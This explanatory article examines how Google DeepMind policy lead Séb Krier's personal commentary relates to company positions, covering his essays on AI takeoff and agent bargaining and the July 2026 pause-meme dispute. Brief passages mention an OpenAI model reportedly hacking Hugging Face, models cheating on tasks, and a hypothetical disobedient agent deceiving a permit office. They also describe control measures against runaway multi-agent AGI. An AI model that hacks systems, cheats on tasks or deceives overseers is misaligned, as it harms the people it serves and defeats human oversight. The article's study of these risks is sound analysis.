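# Séb Krier's public commentary on AGI governance while working at Google DeepMind

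## Who is Séb Krier, and how does he separate his own views from his employer's?

Sébastien (Séb) Krier is a lawyer turned AI policy specialist who works at Google DeepMind on the governance of the most advanced AI systems. He also comments on that subject under his own name in essays, in interviews and above all on X, where he had about 25,000 followers in July 2026, according to Liron Shapira, a critic who hosts the AI-risk podcast *Doom Debates*. Because his job and his personal commentary cover the same subject, readers often have to work out whether a statement belongs to one or the other.

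Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. In Benzell and Fradkin's *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, an episode of the economics podcast *Justified Posteriors*, Krier favors a similar definition from his colleague Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who describes AGI as a system that does most of the standard cognitive tasks people do. Krier dislikes definitions that depend on economic impact, because a government could then stop a system from counting as AGI by banning it. AGI governance covers the laws, institutions, company rules and agreements that shape how people build and use such systems.

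A company position is a view that Google DeepMind states itself or that an executive states on its behalf. For years, the obvious person to do so was Demis Hassabis, the chief executive. He gave up day-to-day leadership in August 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), and Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, took over the unit. People who speak only for themselves speak in a personal capacity, and a disclaimer is a statement that they are doing so.

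### Career and job titles

Krier studied law at King's College London and took a master's in public administration at University College London. He practised at the international law firms Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer and Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, specialising in international disputes and human rights, according to the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust's *Sebastien Krier*. In 2018 he joined the UK government's Office for Artificial Intelligence as a policy adviser. He became its head of regulation and led what the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Séb Krier* calls the world's first comprehensive review of AI in the public sector. He also represented Britain at the OECD, the World Economic Forum and other bodies. He then worked as an independent consultant, and later as a senior technology policy researcher at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, before joining DeepMind.

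Sources give different titles for Krier's job at DeepMind. The Rowntree biography, online by May 2024, describes him as an "international policy manager". MATS's *Sebastien Krier (Seb)*, a page from a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him as "Policy Development & Strategy Manager" in a copy saved in December 2025. He had probably changed roles by then, because his LinkedIn page, as Shapira reads it out, lists him as "Frontier Policy Development Lead" from September 2025. Foresight Institute's *Séb Krier* uses the same title in a copy from June 2026. Benzell and Fradkin, in an episode that seems to date from 2026, call him both "AGI Policy Dev Lead" and "policy lead for AGI".

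Some of the differences between these job descriptions arise because institutes rarely update a speaker's biography, but they still affect how much authority a reader gives him. The undated Knight page describes him as leading "policy development and strategy at Google DeepMind", which sounds like the whole company's policy. "Frontier Policy Development Lead" is narrower, because the industry uses "frontier" to mean the most capable models, and developing a policy is different from deciding it.

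Krier's description of his job fits the narrower reading. He told Benzell and Fradkin that part of it is research he starts himself, on topics such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and who is liable when an AI agent causes harm. The rest is responding to outside events, such as California's AI law SB 53 or the fight over whether federal law should override state AI laws. He writes analysis and sometimes memos to executives, manages researchers on some projects, and passes information between the lawyers and the technical staff. When asked how such work is measured, he gave the example of a goal to develop a consistent position on an issue within two or three months.

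That example matters because Krier helps prepare the company's positions on AGI policy and also publishes his own views on the subject. In the same interview, he described the outside writing as "very separate" from his day-to-day work and said he does it out of personal interest, adding of his employer, "they seem fine with it so far". He said he spends an hour a day on X, then said up to two. This is the most direct account he has given of the arrangement, though it is his own and comes from a friendly interview.

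### Where he publishes, and what each place tells the reader

Of Krier's public writing, the papers he writes with colleagues are the most closely tied to Google DeepMind. An anonymous and apparently machine-written profile, *Séb Krier*, lists him as a co-author of *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025) and as an essayist on AI Policy Perspectives, which it describes as a DeepMind blog. Researchers conventionally list their employer under their names on a paper. This identifies where the work comes from but doesn't indicate whether the management agrees with it.

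Krier's views are most clearly labelled as his own in his essays for outside institutes. The Cosmos Institute, a non-profit that funds technologists and philosophers working on AI, published his *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, a long essay about AI agents that negotiate on people's behalf. Its editors open by stating that he leads the Frontier Policy Development team at Google DeepMind and that he "writes in a personal capacity." Readers can therefore see both that his job might give him an interest in the subject and that the company hasn't endorsed the argument. The ideas are harder to separate from his employer, because Krier draws on work by two Google DeepMind researchers, Nenad Tomašev and Joel Leibo, and their colleagues. His picture of a coming economy of AI agents relies on a 2025 paper by Tomašev and colleagues, and his image of social progress as a patchwork quilt comes from Leibo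 and colleagues.

Krier has his own Substack newsletter, Technologik. The newsletter directory Reletter gives its tagline as "A place where I can write long things" and counts two issues. In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a Technologik essay about AI that helps to build better AI, Krier neither names his employer nor includes a disclaimer, even though the essay is about what it costs companies like his to train models and why they need to release products. He writes that "we are already using AI to filter data", to write better code and to build experimental setups, but the essay doesn't make clear whether "we" means the AI field or Google DeepMind. In the acknowledgements he thanks Rohin Shah and Samuel Albanie, who both work on AI at Google DeepMind, but a reader who didn't recognise their names or his would take him for an independent observer.

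A missing disclaimer can therefore mislead readers in two ways. If the page names the employer, they may take a private opinion for a corporate one. If it doesn't, as on Technologik, they may miss that the author has a stake in the subject. A disclaimer addresses only the first problem, while disclosing where the author works addresses the second.

In interviews, the host identifies Krier's employer and sometimes adds that he is speaking for himself. Daniel Faggella, who interviewed Krier for the first episode of a series on AGI governance, introduces him in *Sébastien Krier* as someone who "works in Policy Development and Strategy at Google DeepMind". Benzell and Fradkin introduce him in writing as the company's policy lead for AGI, and say in the next sentence that he is speaking in his personal capacity. On air, Fradkin reminds listeners that Krier "is not speaking on behalf of DeepMind".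 Krier answers "Indeed", everybody laughs, and Fradkin calls it "the usual caveat".

This isn't a contradiction, since his job title is why anyone would want to interview him and listeners need the caveat to know how to take his answers. The distinction is hard to keep up for an hour, though. About half an hour in, Benzell asks what "the DeepMind team" would want to read from economists, and Krier answers with his own wish list without repeating that he can't speak for the team. Discussing the old worry that engineers would have to write human values down as a mathematical objective, he says "this is not actually what we do, I think, with models". He may well be speaking as an employee when he says "we", even though "I think" marks the remark as his own view.

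### The X account

Krier's own views are hardest to separate from his employer's in his posts on X, although these ought to be his most personal channel. Two saved copies of his profile text survive from 2026, and neither shows both whom he works for and whether he posts for himself. The June copy names Google DeepMind but has no disclaimer. The October copy says "views my own & not employer's" but leaves out the company's name.

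Neither Krier nor Google DeepMind explains the new wording in any of the sources on the episode, so his reason is unknown. The copies show only that he made the edit at some point in about four months. That period includes the last week of July, when critics attacked a meme he had posted about pausing AI development and, as Shapira reported on 27 July, he made the account private. Google DeepMind also changed its leadership in that period. The edit may be related to the criticism, the leadership change or neither, since people often rewrite their profiles for no particular reason.

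Krier's posts, which also survive in copies, cover both roles. When Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, he announced it as "our latest model", where "our" can only mean the company's. He also praised Gemini 3, Google's main AI model of late 2025. That praise is harder to classify because he may simply have liked the model, as many people outside Google did. But praise from an employee is different evidence of a model's quality than praise from an outsider.

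Both products came out before June 2026, so the two saved profiles don't show the wording of his profile on those days. Even the October wording would do little to sort such posts, since a profile line applies equally to a product launch, a thread on liability law and a joke about conferences. Readers have to judge each post separately, with help from its pronouns and subject. When he shares company news as "we", he is speaking as an employee, whatever the wording of his profile, while an argument he makes as "I" about how society should handle AGI is most naturally read as his own.

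### What a disclaimer can and cannot do

Alexander Lerchner, a senior staff scientist at Google DeepMind and a colleague of Krier's, ran into the limits of disclaimers in the spring of 2026. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Lerchner argues that no computer program can be conscious. He rejects computational functionalism, the hypothesis that subjective experience arises from the right abstract pattern of causes and effects, whatever material the pattern runs in. He argues that symbolic computation isn't an intrinsic physical process, so a machine can simulate experience without having any. The paper went up on the philosophy index PhilPapers on 9 March. PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) reports 28,304 downloads within six weeks, a very large number for a philosophy paper.

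The technology site 404 Media covered the paper under the headline *Google DeepMind Paper Argues LLMs Will Never Be Conscious* and contrasted it with Hassabis's public statements. The Verge reported in a short item that after 404 Media asked for comment, the DeepMind letterhead disappeared from the paper and a notice that it represented the author's "personal views" moved to the top. The item, which survives in a copy under the heading *From ChatGPT to Gemini*, doesn't identify who made the changes.

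The word "moved" implies that the paper had a disclaimer from the start, lower down, and that the letterhead above it had been giving readers the opposite impression. The disclaimer's wording may have been fine. Readers also use other signs to judge who is speaking, and a corporate letterhead on the first page influences them more than a sentence further down.

Once the notice was prominent, it gave careful reporters something to cite, and PPC Land reported that Lerchner works at the company and that his findings do not reflect its views. The notice also gave Google DeepMind grounds to say that it had never taken a position on machine consciousness. But others could describe the paper as the company's. The 404 Media headline still includes "Google DeepMind Paper". Barrientos, in *Google DeepMind Paper Argues LLMs Will Never Gain Consciousness*, went further, saying that the company's "internal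 research" contradicts what Hassabis has claimed about AGI.

That supposed contradiction is weak because AGI is about what a system can do, while Lerchner's paper is about whether a system feels anything, so he and the chief executive could both be right. But the company's name on the paper made a clash between the scientist and the chief executive look like news, and a personal-views notice doesn't keep that name out of the coverage.

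Readers are less likely to see Krier's disclaimer on X than Lerchner's notice, which was moved to the top of the paper's first page. Krier's disclaimer is in his profile, but people mostly see his posts in their own feeds, in screenshots, or quoted by someone who is angry about them. Leaving the company's name out of the profile doesn't hide the connection either. Shapira showed his audience who had posted the July meme by reading out the job title on Krier's LinkedIn page.

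## Which questions does he discuss in public, and what does he argue?

Krier mostly writes about how fast very capable AI will change society and which institutions should handle the change. He expects models to improve quickly and the economy to follow more slowly. He'd rather rely on markets, courts and local democracy than on one central authority for AI. He discusses speed in his essay on recursive self-improvement and institutions in his essay on Coasean bargaining.

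### Recursive self-improvement

Krier discusses recursive self-improvement, in which people use AI to build better AI, which then speeds up the next round. In the most extreme version, a "hard takeoff", AI far surpasses human ability within hours or days. In an undated Technologik essay that seems to be from 2026, Krier accepts that models will get better faster but doubts that society will change just as fast. He thinks people conflate these two claims.

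Krier has reservations even about the models, and the first is financial. Training frontier models takes huge amounts of capital, and investors will only fund losses for so long. He quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said he couldn't commit to a trillion dollars a year of computing power for 2027, because the company would go bankrupt if growth were fivefold a year instead of tenfold. So labs have to get people using their products to pay for the next model, and Krier adds that labs also learn from that use what their models are good and bad at.

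Krier also writes that when 95% of a process is automated, the remaining 5% can set the pace, whether that 5% is taste, creativity or bureaucracy. If AI eliminated 95 days of a 100-day project, the remaining five days would limit the speedup to twentyfold, however good the AI got. A twentyfold speedup would still be extraordinary. The argument therefore rules out an instant explosion, but it rules out a very fast one only if the part AI can't yet do is larger than 5% or hard to shrink.

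Krier considers that it might shrink. Indian drug companies in the 1990s got around expensive Western research by inventing much cheaper ways to manufacture, and AI might find similar workarounds. But he argues that the Indian companies still needed years of trial and regulatory work.

He also thinks the models may be better at exploiting an existing paradigm than at creating a new one. He expects fast progress where feedback is plentiful and clear, but is less sure that AI will produce the new abstractions that the next stage of AI research may need. He thinks researchers and AI agents will at first make those discoveries together.

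The wider economy has its own obstacles, such as court cases, regulation, old computer systems and customers who are slow to change their habits. Krier grants that an economy of machines trading with machines could grow very fast without waiting for human shoppers. In his example, a person tells an AI system to invent and mass-produce a cure for Alzheimer's. The agent running the research needs a hundred times more computing power, so it pays a second agent to build a data center. The second pays a third to mine silicon, copper and steel, and the third pays a fourth to build a fusion reactor for the mining equipment. Trillions of dollars change hands, and 99.9% of the activity is between machines.

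But Krier thinks the chain stays tied to the human world because a human goal started it. A cure has to work in human bodies, and somebody has to approve it. The mines and reactors need land, permits and power. He concludes that there are "no runaway scenarios" as long as AI systems follow instructions.

### What the forecast depends on

Much of Krier's argument depends on an assumption he states openly, that AI systems stay broadly aligned, meaning that they do what the people in charge of them intend. He doesn't think alignment has to be perfect, since companies and governments have always managed employees and agents whose interests differ from their own.

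Part of the argument survives without the assumption that AI systems are obedient. A disobedient system still needs electricity, chips and robots, and still has to wait for someone or something to build them. But the argument no longer shows that the system would serve human purposes. In the Alzheimer's example, the agent that orders the data center could keep buying computing power for ends that nobody gave it, and a permit process would do much less to restrain a system willing to deceive the permit office. Obedience alone doesn't secure the conclusion either, because a person could give an obedient system a reckless or hostile goal.

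Krier predicts that AI won't set off a "super-exponential takeoff" in the wider economy this decade, even if models keep improving rapidly.

When Benzell and Fradkin asked what would change his mind, he named startling inventions outside mathematics and coding, very fast adoption by businesses, and AI labs that need far fewer people to train much better models. He said he expects the first two to some degree anyway, but didn't say how much of either would prove him wrong.

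Krier also claims that automating AI research will speed up safety work along with everything else. He reasons that companies and their customers don't want agents that cheat on tasks or are vulnerable to attackers, so some of the same engineering effort will go into fixing those faults. But safety work can still fall behind if the models' abilities grow faster than people's ability to check them.

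### Coasean bargaining

Krier's positive proposal starts with the standard economic problem that people's actions often impose costs on others. Governments usually respond with a rule or a tax. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out that the people involved could sometimes make a deal instead. In an example from CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, fishermen pay the owners of banana plantations to grow fewer bananas, and both sides are better off.

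Such deals are rare because of transaction costs, which include the effort of finding the other people affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing the result. Krier thinks AI agents could cut these costs enough for people to bargain over things they now leave to blanket rules. Everyone would have a personal agent that knows their preferences and negotiates with other agents. If your child has asthma, your agent could charge diesel trucks for using your street, and a truck's agent would either pay or choose another route.

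For example, suppose Ana would pay up to $120 to continue her party after 11 p.m., and Ben next door would accept the noise for $80. A local rule gives Ben the right to quiet after 11. If Ana pays him $100, each of them gains $20. But if arranging the deal costs them $50 in time and awkwardness, that exceeds their combined gain of $40, so the party stops even though it was worth more to Ana than the quiet was to Ben. If their agents can settle the matter for $1, the party continues and they are $39 better off in total.

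On the podcast, Krier suggested keeping the 11 p.m. threshold and using it to switch the right from one neighbour to the other. Before 11, Ben would have to pay Ana for silence. She'd want at least $120, but silence is worth only $80 to him, so the party continues then too. When bargaining is easy, the rule determines who would have to pay, but the party happens either way.

This result doesn't hold when people have unequal means. Suppose Ben has a newborn and wouldn't accept less than $200 for the noise, but has only $50 to spend. After 11, Ana can't afford to buy him out, so the street is quiet. Before 11, he can't afford to buy her out, so the party continues. The outcome now depends on who had the right to begin with. Krier accepts this and calls the initial allocation of rights a constitutional choice. He would start with the rights existing law provides and leave changes to democratic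 politics. He would also decide some matters, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by equal votes instead of willingness to pay.

### Unequal and unfaithful agents

Rich people might also have better agents. A reader commenting on the essay at the Cosmos Institute worried that someone with a more powerful agent could cheat the payment system and bribe whoever enforces the rules. Krier argues in the essay that the technology will get cheap, much as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and that governments or charities could give poorer people vouchers for agents or computing power. He also thinks 10,000 residents of a poor neighbourhood could use their agents to form a coalition against a polluting factory almost instantly, which they can't do today.

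The phone comparison doesn't quite work, because phones don't negotiate against each other, and in a negotiation a small advantage in skill can move money from one side to the other. Krier himself brought up some evidence of this when he told Benzell and Fradkin about an Anthropic experiment in which agents traded items for the company's employees. He said he had only glanced at the experiment, but as he remembered it, everyone was happy, even though people with more capable models got better deals and the others didn't notice what they had missed. If he remembered correctly, a voucher for a basic agent would let people into the market but wouldn't put them on equal terms.

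Large groups raise another difficulty, which easier bargaining doesn't remove. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) explains that private bargaining among three or more parties can fail to settle because some of them can always offer each other a different deal. Suppose three neighbours can share $100 if they all cooperate, but any two can get $90 without the third. An even split gives each about $33, so two of them leave and take $45 each. The one left out then offers one of the pair $50 to switch, and so on. The three would need at least $135 in total for no pair to gain by leaving. Faster agents would only repeat this cycle more quickly. Coase knew of such arguments and said they hadn't changed his views.

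Krier proposes rules that could stop the circling. When a developer wants to build in a neighbourhood, homeowners could join a bargaining club and privately enter the lowest payment they'd accept. Software would turn these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, with everybody paid at a common price. He says members would do best to answer honestly, since padding their number wouldn't raise their payment. That's true for most members, but if everyone must get at least their minimum, the person with the highest minimum sets the price for all and can gain by exaggerating. Krier's second safeguard deals with this better, because owners who claim a very high price would regularly pay tax on that amount.

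An agent might also serve someone other than its user, such as the company that sells it. Krier describes three nested layers of control. The law sets the outer limit, the company's terms of service come next, and within those the agent works for its user. He relies mainly on competition to keep agents loyal, because users can leave a bad agent for a better one. He admits that the hardest part is showing that an agent is aligned with its user. This is a bigger problem for his argument than he allows, because people can only abandon a bad agent if they notice that it's bad, and by his account people in the Anthropic experiment didn't notice.

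### What is left for the state

Krier argues that courts must still enforce the agents' contracts and that legislatures must define the rights people bargain over. He also says bargaining can't deal with a terrorist who wants to release a pathogen, so the state must forbid some actions outright and prevent catastrophic ones. He rejects both a government monopoly over AI labs and the libertarian view that society can do without the state.

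A government can break its own promises, and no higher court will make it keep them. Krier raises this problem, crediting the economist Daron Acemoglu. Krier proposes making government more transparent through automated audits and monitoring for corruption. That would make breaking a promise more politically damaging, but the government would still run or permit the systems that monitor it.

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Bullock, Hammond and Krier warn that AGI could push free societies towards either a despotic state or one too weak to govern. Justin Bullock, the lead author, compares this to walking a high wire between authoritarianism and anarchy in ARI's *Future Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*. In his Coasean essay, Krier is more hopeful that AI itself will help governments avoid both outcomes.

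He doesn't expect his bargaining system to arrive soon. He told Benzell and Fradkin that agents might be good at managing calendars within a couple of years, but handling noise disputes would take longer because local councils would have to adopt the technology. When Benzell described a dystopia in which an algorithm turns everyone's questionnaire answers into policy, Krier agreed that it was undesirable and said people should keep some things, such as being a good neighbour, out of the market. The Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* announced a live test of cooperation between agents at Edge Esmeralda, an experimental temporary town. Most earlier experiments had used artificial settings.

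### AGI as many systems

Both essays rest on Krier's view that AGI will be a mixture of large models, cheaper specialised ones and agents built on top of them, rather than a single all-knowing machine. He expects this because running the biggest model for every small task would waste money. He also borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that much useful knowledge is local and unwritten, and concludes that software close to the user can supply knowledge that a giant central model lacks.

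*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin, Julian Jacobs, Krier and Simon Osindero, all of Google DeepMind, examines the safety implications. It suggests that AGI could first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might ask a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends. Tests of any single agent would miss what the group can do, and there might be no clear moment when AGI arrives.

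Their remedy is to design the market in which agents trade. Agents would operate in a controlled environment, with identities tied to legal owners, deposits that they forfeit for bad behaviour, and circuit breakers that halt trading when activity looks dangerous. Baseline safety tests for each agent, human oversight and regulation would add further layers of protection, so that one failure doesn't bring down the whole system.

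The paper puts more emphasis on risk than Krier's solo essays do. In the Coasean essay, Krier argues that competition pushes companies to offer loyal agents, but Tomašev and colleagues point out that safety checks take time and computing power, so safer agents may lose to careless ones. Krier mocks the sugar tax as clumsy and top-down, while the paper recommends taxes on agents that burden others. He dismisses runaway scenarios for obedient AI in the self-improvement essay, yet the paper includes emergency controls against runaway intelligence. These positions are compatible if one reads the paper as the list of rules that his hoped-for market would need, but someone who had read only the essays would underestimate how many rules that is. Since five people wrote the paper, it's impossible to tell how much of the caution is Krier's.

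### Alignment and the odds of catastrophe

Krier came to AI partly through Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which warned that a powerful system might pursue a badly chosen goal with disastrous results. He told Benzell and Fradkin that alignment has turned out easier than he would have guessed a decade ago. He thinks today's models are mostly good at doing what their users intend, though he acknowledges that they sometimes cheat on their tasks or behave in ways their makers didn't expect. He worries more about people misusing AI than about AI turning against people, and overall he expects that "this goes rather well".

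He gives no probability of catastrophe in that interview or in either solo essay, though many AI researchers do, often calling it "p(doom)". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the panic in September 2026 when millions of people learned that researchers routinely put the risk at 10%, 20% or more. On the podcast, Krier complained about claims that nobody can test. If a model behaves well, he said, someone can always reply that it's hiding its true aims. He also objected that people call a model misaligned without first saying what aligned behaviour would be.

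The Cosmos Institute, which published Krier's Coasean piece, also published *Not Even Wrong*, an essay that argues against such numbers. It says a forecaster's excellent record on elections doesn't tell us whether the same person's estimate for an unprecedented event is any good. That's a strong reason not to treat 20% as a measurement, but a weaker reason to stop asking for estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 30% disagree about what governments should do, and words such as "unlikely" can hide that disagreement. Krier's "rather well" is similarly vague, since it could describe a 1% risk or a 15% one.

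### The range of subjects

Outside these main themes, Krier discusses law, economics and culture. The Knight First Amendment Institute lists the effects of new technology on democracy and human rights among his subjects. He wants economists to work out how AGI would affect taxation and different countries, and has said he worries more about a call center in Hyderabad than about office workers in North America. He also posts jokes on X, including one that Benzell retold on the podcast, in which three cavemen sit on a panel about fire. The first says fire is bad, the second says it's good, and the third calls for balancing the upsides and downsides, to wild applause.

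He barely discusses Google's own conduct in his longer pieces. Neither solo essay discusses the company's military contracts, safety reporting or lobbying, and none of these came up in his interview with Benzell and Fradkin. The military work was controversial enough that *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on Hassabis's proposals for regulating AI, devotes a section to Google's agreement with the Department of War.

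## Do his posts show what Google DeepMind thinks?

Krier's posts are weak evidence of what Google DeepMind thinks, though they are good evidence of his own views as a well-placed employee. Many readers treat them as stronger evidence of the company's views than they are, partly because of how other people introduce him.

### How other people label him

Faggella introduces Krier only by his job, without the caveat some other hosts and editors add that he speaks in a personal capacity. Shapira emphasizes Krier's employer the most. In his July 2026 episode about the meme, he calls Krier "a key Google DeepMind policy leader" and repeats the job title more than a dozen times. He mentions no disclaimer, though Krier's profile may not have had one then.

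Shapira interprets what employees of other companies say in much the same way. As far as he knows, Roon, the pseudonymous OpenAI employee whose post started the argument, isn't in senior leadership. Shapira still counts Roon's opinion as a sign of momentum towards a pause, because people treat Roon as "taking the temperature of OpenAI".

Writers do the same with research papers. In April 2025 a group of Google DeepMind researchers published a long paper on AGI safety, and Clark (2025), in *Import AI 407*, covered it under the heading "DeepMind sees AGI by 2030". But the researchers wrote that they were "highly uncertain" about timing and found 2030 "plausible", as quoted by Fortune (2025), which then called this "Google's statement". When fourteen of the company's researchers published a position paper on what might follow AGI, Mentat used the headline *DeepMind argues against the singularity*.

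Naming Krier's employer helps readers see what he knows about and what he might gain. Attributing his arguments to the company is a problem.

### The July 2026 meme

Nearly everything on record about the meme, including the account of what Krier's defenders said, comes from Shapira, one of its critics. No first-hand statement has turned up from Krier, Google, the defenders or Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI US, who also objected to the meme.

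On 25 July 2026, Roon wrote on X that if "we" could coordinate a global slowdown in AI capabilities that day, "I would likely press that magic button." This would be a coordinated pause, in which developers, and perhaps governments, agree to stop or slow the development of more capable AI together. News had just broken that an OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Shapira thinks incidents like this were making a pause more popular.

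Krier replied that evening with "MFW", internet shorthand for "my face when", and a cartoon. One character wears a PauseAI hat and another wears a hat with the logo of LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated the dangers of AI. Both say "We must pause." A figure with a troll face, a stock internet cartoon, holds a rifle in the bottom right corner.

Shapira believes the armed figure represents Krier, because its purple background resembles the one in Krier's profile picture. He also points to an open door, and thinks the joke is that the campaigners are invading and the figure is defending his home. Krier may have meant something else.

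Elmore and Shapira criticised the post over the next two days. By the morning of Monday 27 July Krier had made his account private but hadn't deleted the post, so his followers could presumably still see it. Shapira guessed that Krier was trying to turn a public statement into a private one.

Shapira complained that Krier's post seemed to contradict Hassabis, who was then chief executive and had spoken favourably about a coordinated pause, and that people could read it as a threat against PauseAI. He called both "fireable offenses" but added that he wasn't campaigning for Krier to lose his job. He wanted Krier to delete the post and Google to state its policy, and he expected both to happen.

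### Was the image a threat?

According to Shapira, Krier's defenders mainly argued that he had used a known meme format. The gunman is in a separate panel, so he isn't aiming at anybody, even though the barrel lines up with the face under the PauseAI hat. Shapira calls this logic sound, but replies that many people who saw the image wouldn't know the format, and some might think the whole picture shows a single room. He hadn't seen the template before either.

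Others said it was obviously a joke and that Krier was blowing off steam among people who share his sense of humour. Shapira is willing to believe that, and says repeatedly that he isn't making any claim about Krier's intentions. But Krier posted it publicly, and Shapira cites Poe's law, which says that some readers will take any parody of an extreme view as sincere. One defender asked whether a cat playing with string would count as violent by this standard. Shapira replied that a rifle pointing towards a campaigner's face is much easier to judge.

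Shapira is less convincing about the likely harm. He suggests that images like this might raise some people's chance of committing violence from 0.13% to 0.14%. He made up those figures to illustrate the idea, and he has no evidence that this meme made anybody more dangerous. He does have reason to be nervous, since somebody had thrown a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, a few months earlier.

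Some supporters of a pause, Shapira among them, also talk about violence. They want a treaty that governments would enforce, by force if necessary, and the best-known example is an airstrike on an illegal data center. Opponents sometimes call this incitement. Shapira answers that nobody can honestly describe an enforceable treaty without mentioning enforcement, whereas Krier had no need to draw a gun. That's a fair distinction between the two speakers, but the unstable reader Shapira is worried about could misread talk of airstrikes just as easily.

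The last defence was free expression, and some people accused the critics of behaving like a "cancel mob". Shapira sympathises because he also tries to provoke people on his show, but he thinks someone in Krier's position should meet at least the standard a small podcast sets for itself.

Shapira has the stronger argument about how strangers might see the picture, and what Krier meant by it doesn't affect that argument. Krier's meaning does matter when Shapira uses the same picture as evidence about policy, because a post can only show a position that its author holds. A joke in a borrowed format is weak evidence even of its author's position.

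### What Hassabis had said about a pause

At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and every country would pause too. "I think so," he said. According to New Savanna (2026), a blog that reproduces part of the answer from Robert Wright's newsletter, he then described an old "dream" of scientists collaborating on the final steps to AGI in an international body like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

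Hassabis made a milder remark in a different session at Davos, which he shared with Amodei. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said that "a slightly slower pace" might be good for society but "would require some coordination". Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* also reports the two remarks as coming from separate appearances. The clip that Shapira plays seems to join them into one answer. In both remarks, slowing down depends on cooperation, so the edit doesn't reverse what Hassabis meant, but it makes a short reply to a hypothetical question sound more like a worked-out policy.

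The transcript also attributes to Hassabis a remark, at the end of the session, that a longer timeline would be "better for the world". But the transcript is machine-generated, and Transformer attributes the remark to Amodei.

Hassabis had earlier refused to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, because only the signatories would have stopped and he thought everyone, including China, would have to. He also worried that chips would keep improving during a long moratorium, so that when it ended, a lone programmer might have as much computing power at home as a data center has today.

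On 14 July 2026, eleven days before the meme, Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposed an American standards body for the most advanced models. He modelled it on FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that regulates Wall Street brokers under government oversight. Labs would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market.

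The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the danger became serious enough and a slowdown were "deemed necessary". Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that, or on what evidence. Even so, this passage supports Shapira's complaint better than the January clip does, because in it Hassabis proposes an institution that could arrange a slowdown.

Even this text isn't strictly a company position. Hassabis published it on his own Substack, and Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) calls it a "personal manifesto". But he signed it as chief executive, after spending months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other labs. People who deal with Google would reasonably take it as the company's view, and they have no comparable reason to take Krier's cartoon that way.

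### From the meme to the company

In the meme, Krier makes fun of people who say "We must pause." It doesn't show whether he would support a pause that every company and country had joined, which is what Chang asked Hassabis about. Krier may think such a pause would be harmful, in which case he disagrees with Hassabis. But he may only think that nobody could arrange one, and Hassabis himself has said that coordination is the obstacle. Or he may just have been picturing how excited the campaigners would be about Roon's post.

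The context slightly supports Shapira, because Krier chose to reply to a post in which Roon was explicitly talking about a coordinated slowdown. Someone who shared Hassabis's hopes for cooperation would probably have written a different reply.

Even if Krier does oppose a coordinated pause, you can't attribute that view to Google DeepMind without assuming that people in his job only post what the company believes. Shapira sees two ways to resolve the contradiction between Krier and his boss. Google could announce that it now agrees with Krier, or it could say that he never cleared the message and take the post down. Shapira says the "weirdest" outcome would be for Krier and his boss to both keep their jobs with the post still up. But that's what you'd expect if an employee disagreed with his boss and the company tolerated it.

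As an example with made-up numbers, suppose you thought there was a one-in-five chance that Google DeepMind had quietly lost enthusiasm for a coordinated pause, and that a post like Krier's was twice as likely if it had. The post should then raise your estimate to one in three. If you think he would have posted the same joke either way, your estimate should stay at one in five.

Krier's job is the best reason to treat the post as some evidence of Google DeepMind's views, because he helps prepare the company's positions on this subject. The same cartoon from a Google chip designer would be weaker evidence. But his job doesn't give him the authority to set those positions, and he was answering a stranger's post on a Saturday evening.

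The argument over the meme also made it easy to forget the many positions between pausing and racing ahead. A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported that staff from several AI companies had signed a statement asking Washington to back an international effort to develop tools that would help the world "pace" AI development. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet, so somebody could sign the statement and still find Krier's meme funny. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause.

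### Do Krier and the company agree about takeoff?

Krier's essays are more useful for comparison than a cartoon because they contain arguments, especially for his forecast that the wider economy won't take off suddenly this decade.

The April 2025 safety paper is mainly about preventing severe harm from AGI, so much of it doesn't bear on his forecast. But it does assume that AI's abilities will grow without big sudden jumps as long as computing power and research effort rise gradually. It also says that automated research could plausibly set off a runaway feedback loop and leave people very little time to react. Krier's essay fits the assumption of gradual growth well and gives much less weight to the feedback loop. He knew the thinking behind the paper, and its lead author, Rohin Shah, is one of the colleagues he thanks in the essay.

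Krier's views are closest to Hassabis's remarks at Davos. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, Hassabis said that coding and mathematics are easier to automate because people can check the output. He thought that coming up with a new theory, or even the right question, was much harder for AI, and said that hardware might limit how fast AI could improve itself. Krier makes similar points about feedback, new abstractions and the physical world.

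In the Bloomberg interview, Hassabis said that an AI system that is good at 95% of a task is no good if you want to hand over the whole task, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). Krier often uses the same percentage, but he argues that the last 5% of a process limits how much faster the whole can go, whereas Hassabis was talking about reliability. Both conclude that impressive models won't transform work immediately.

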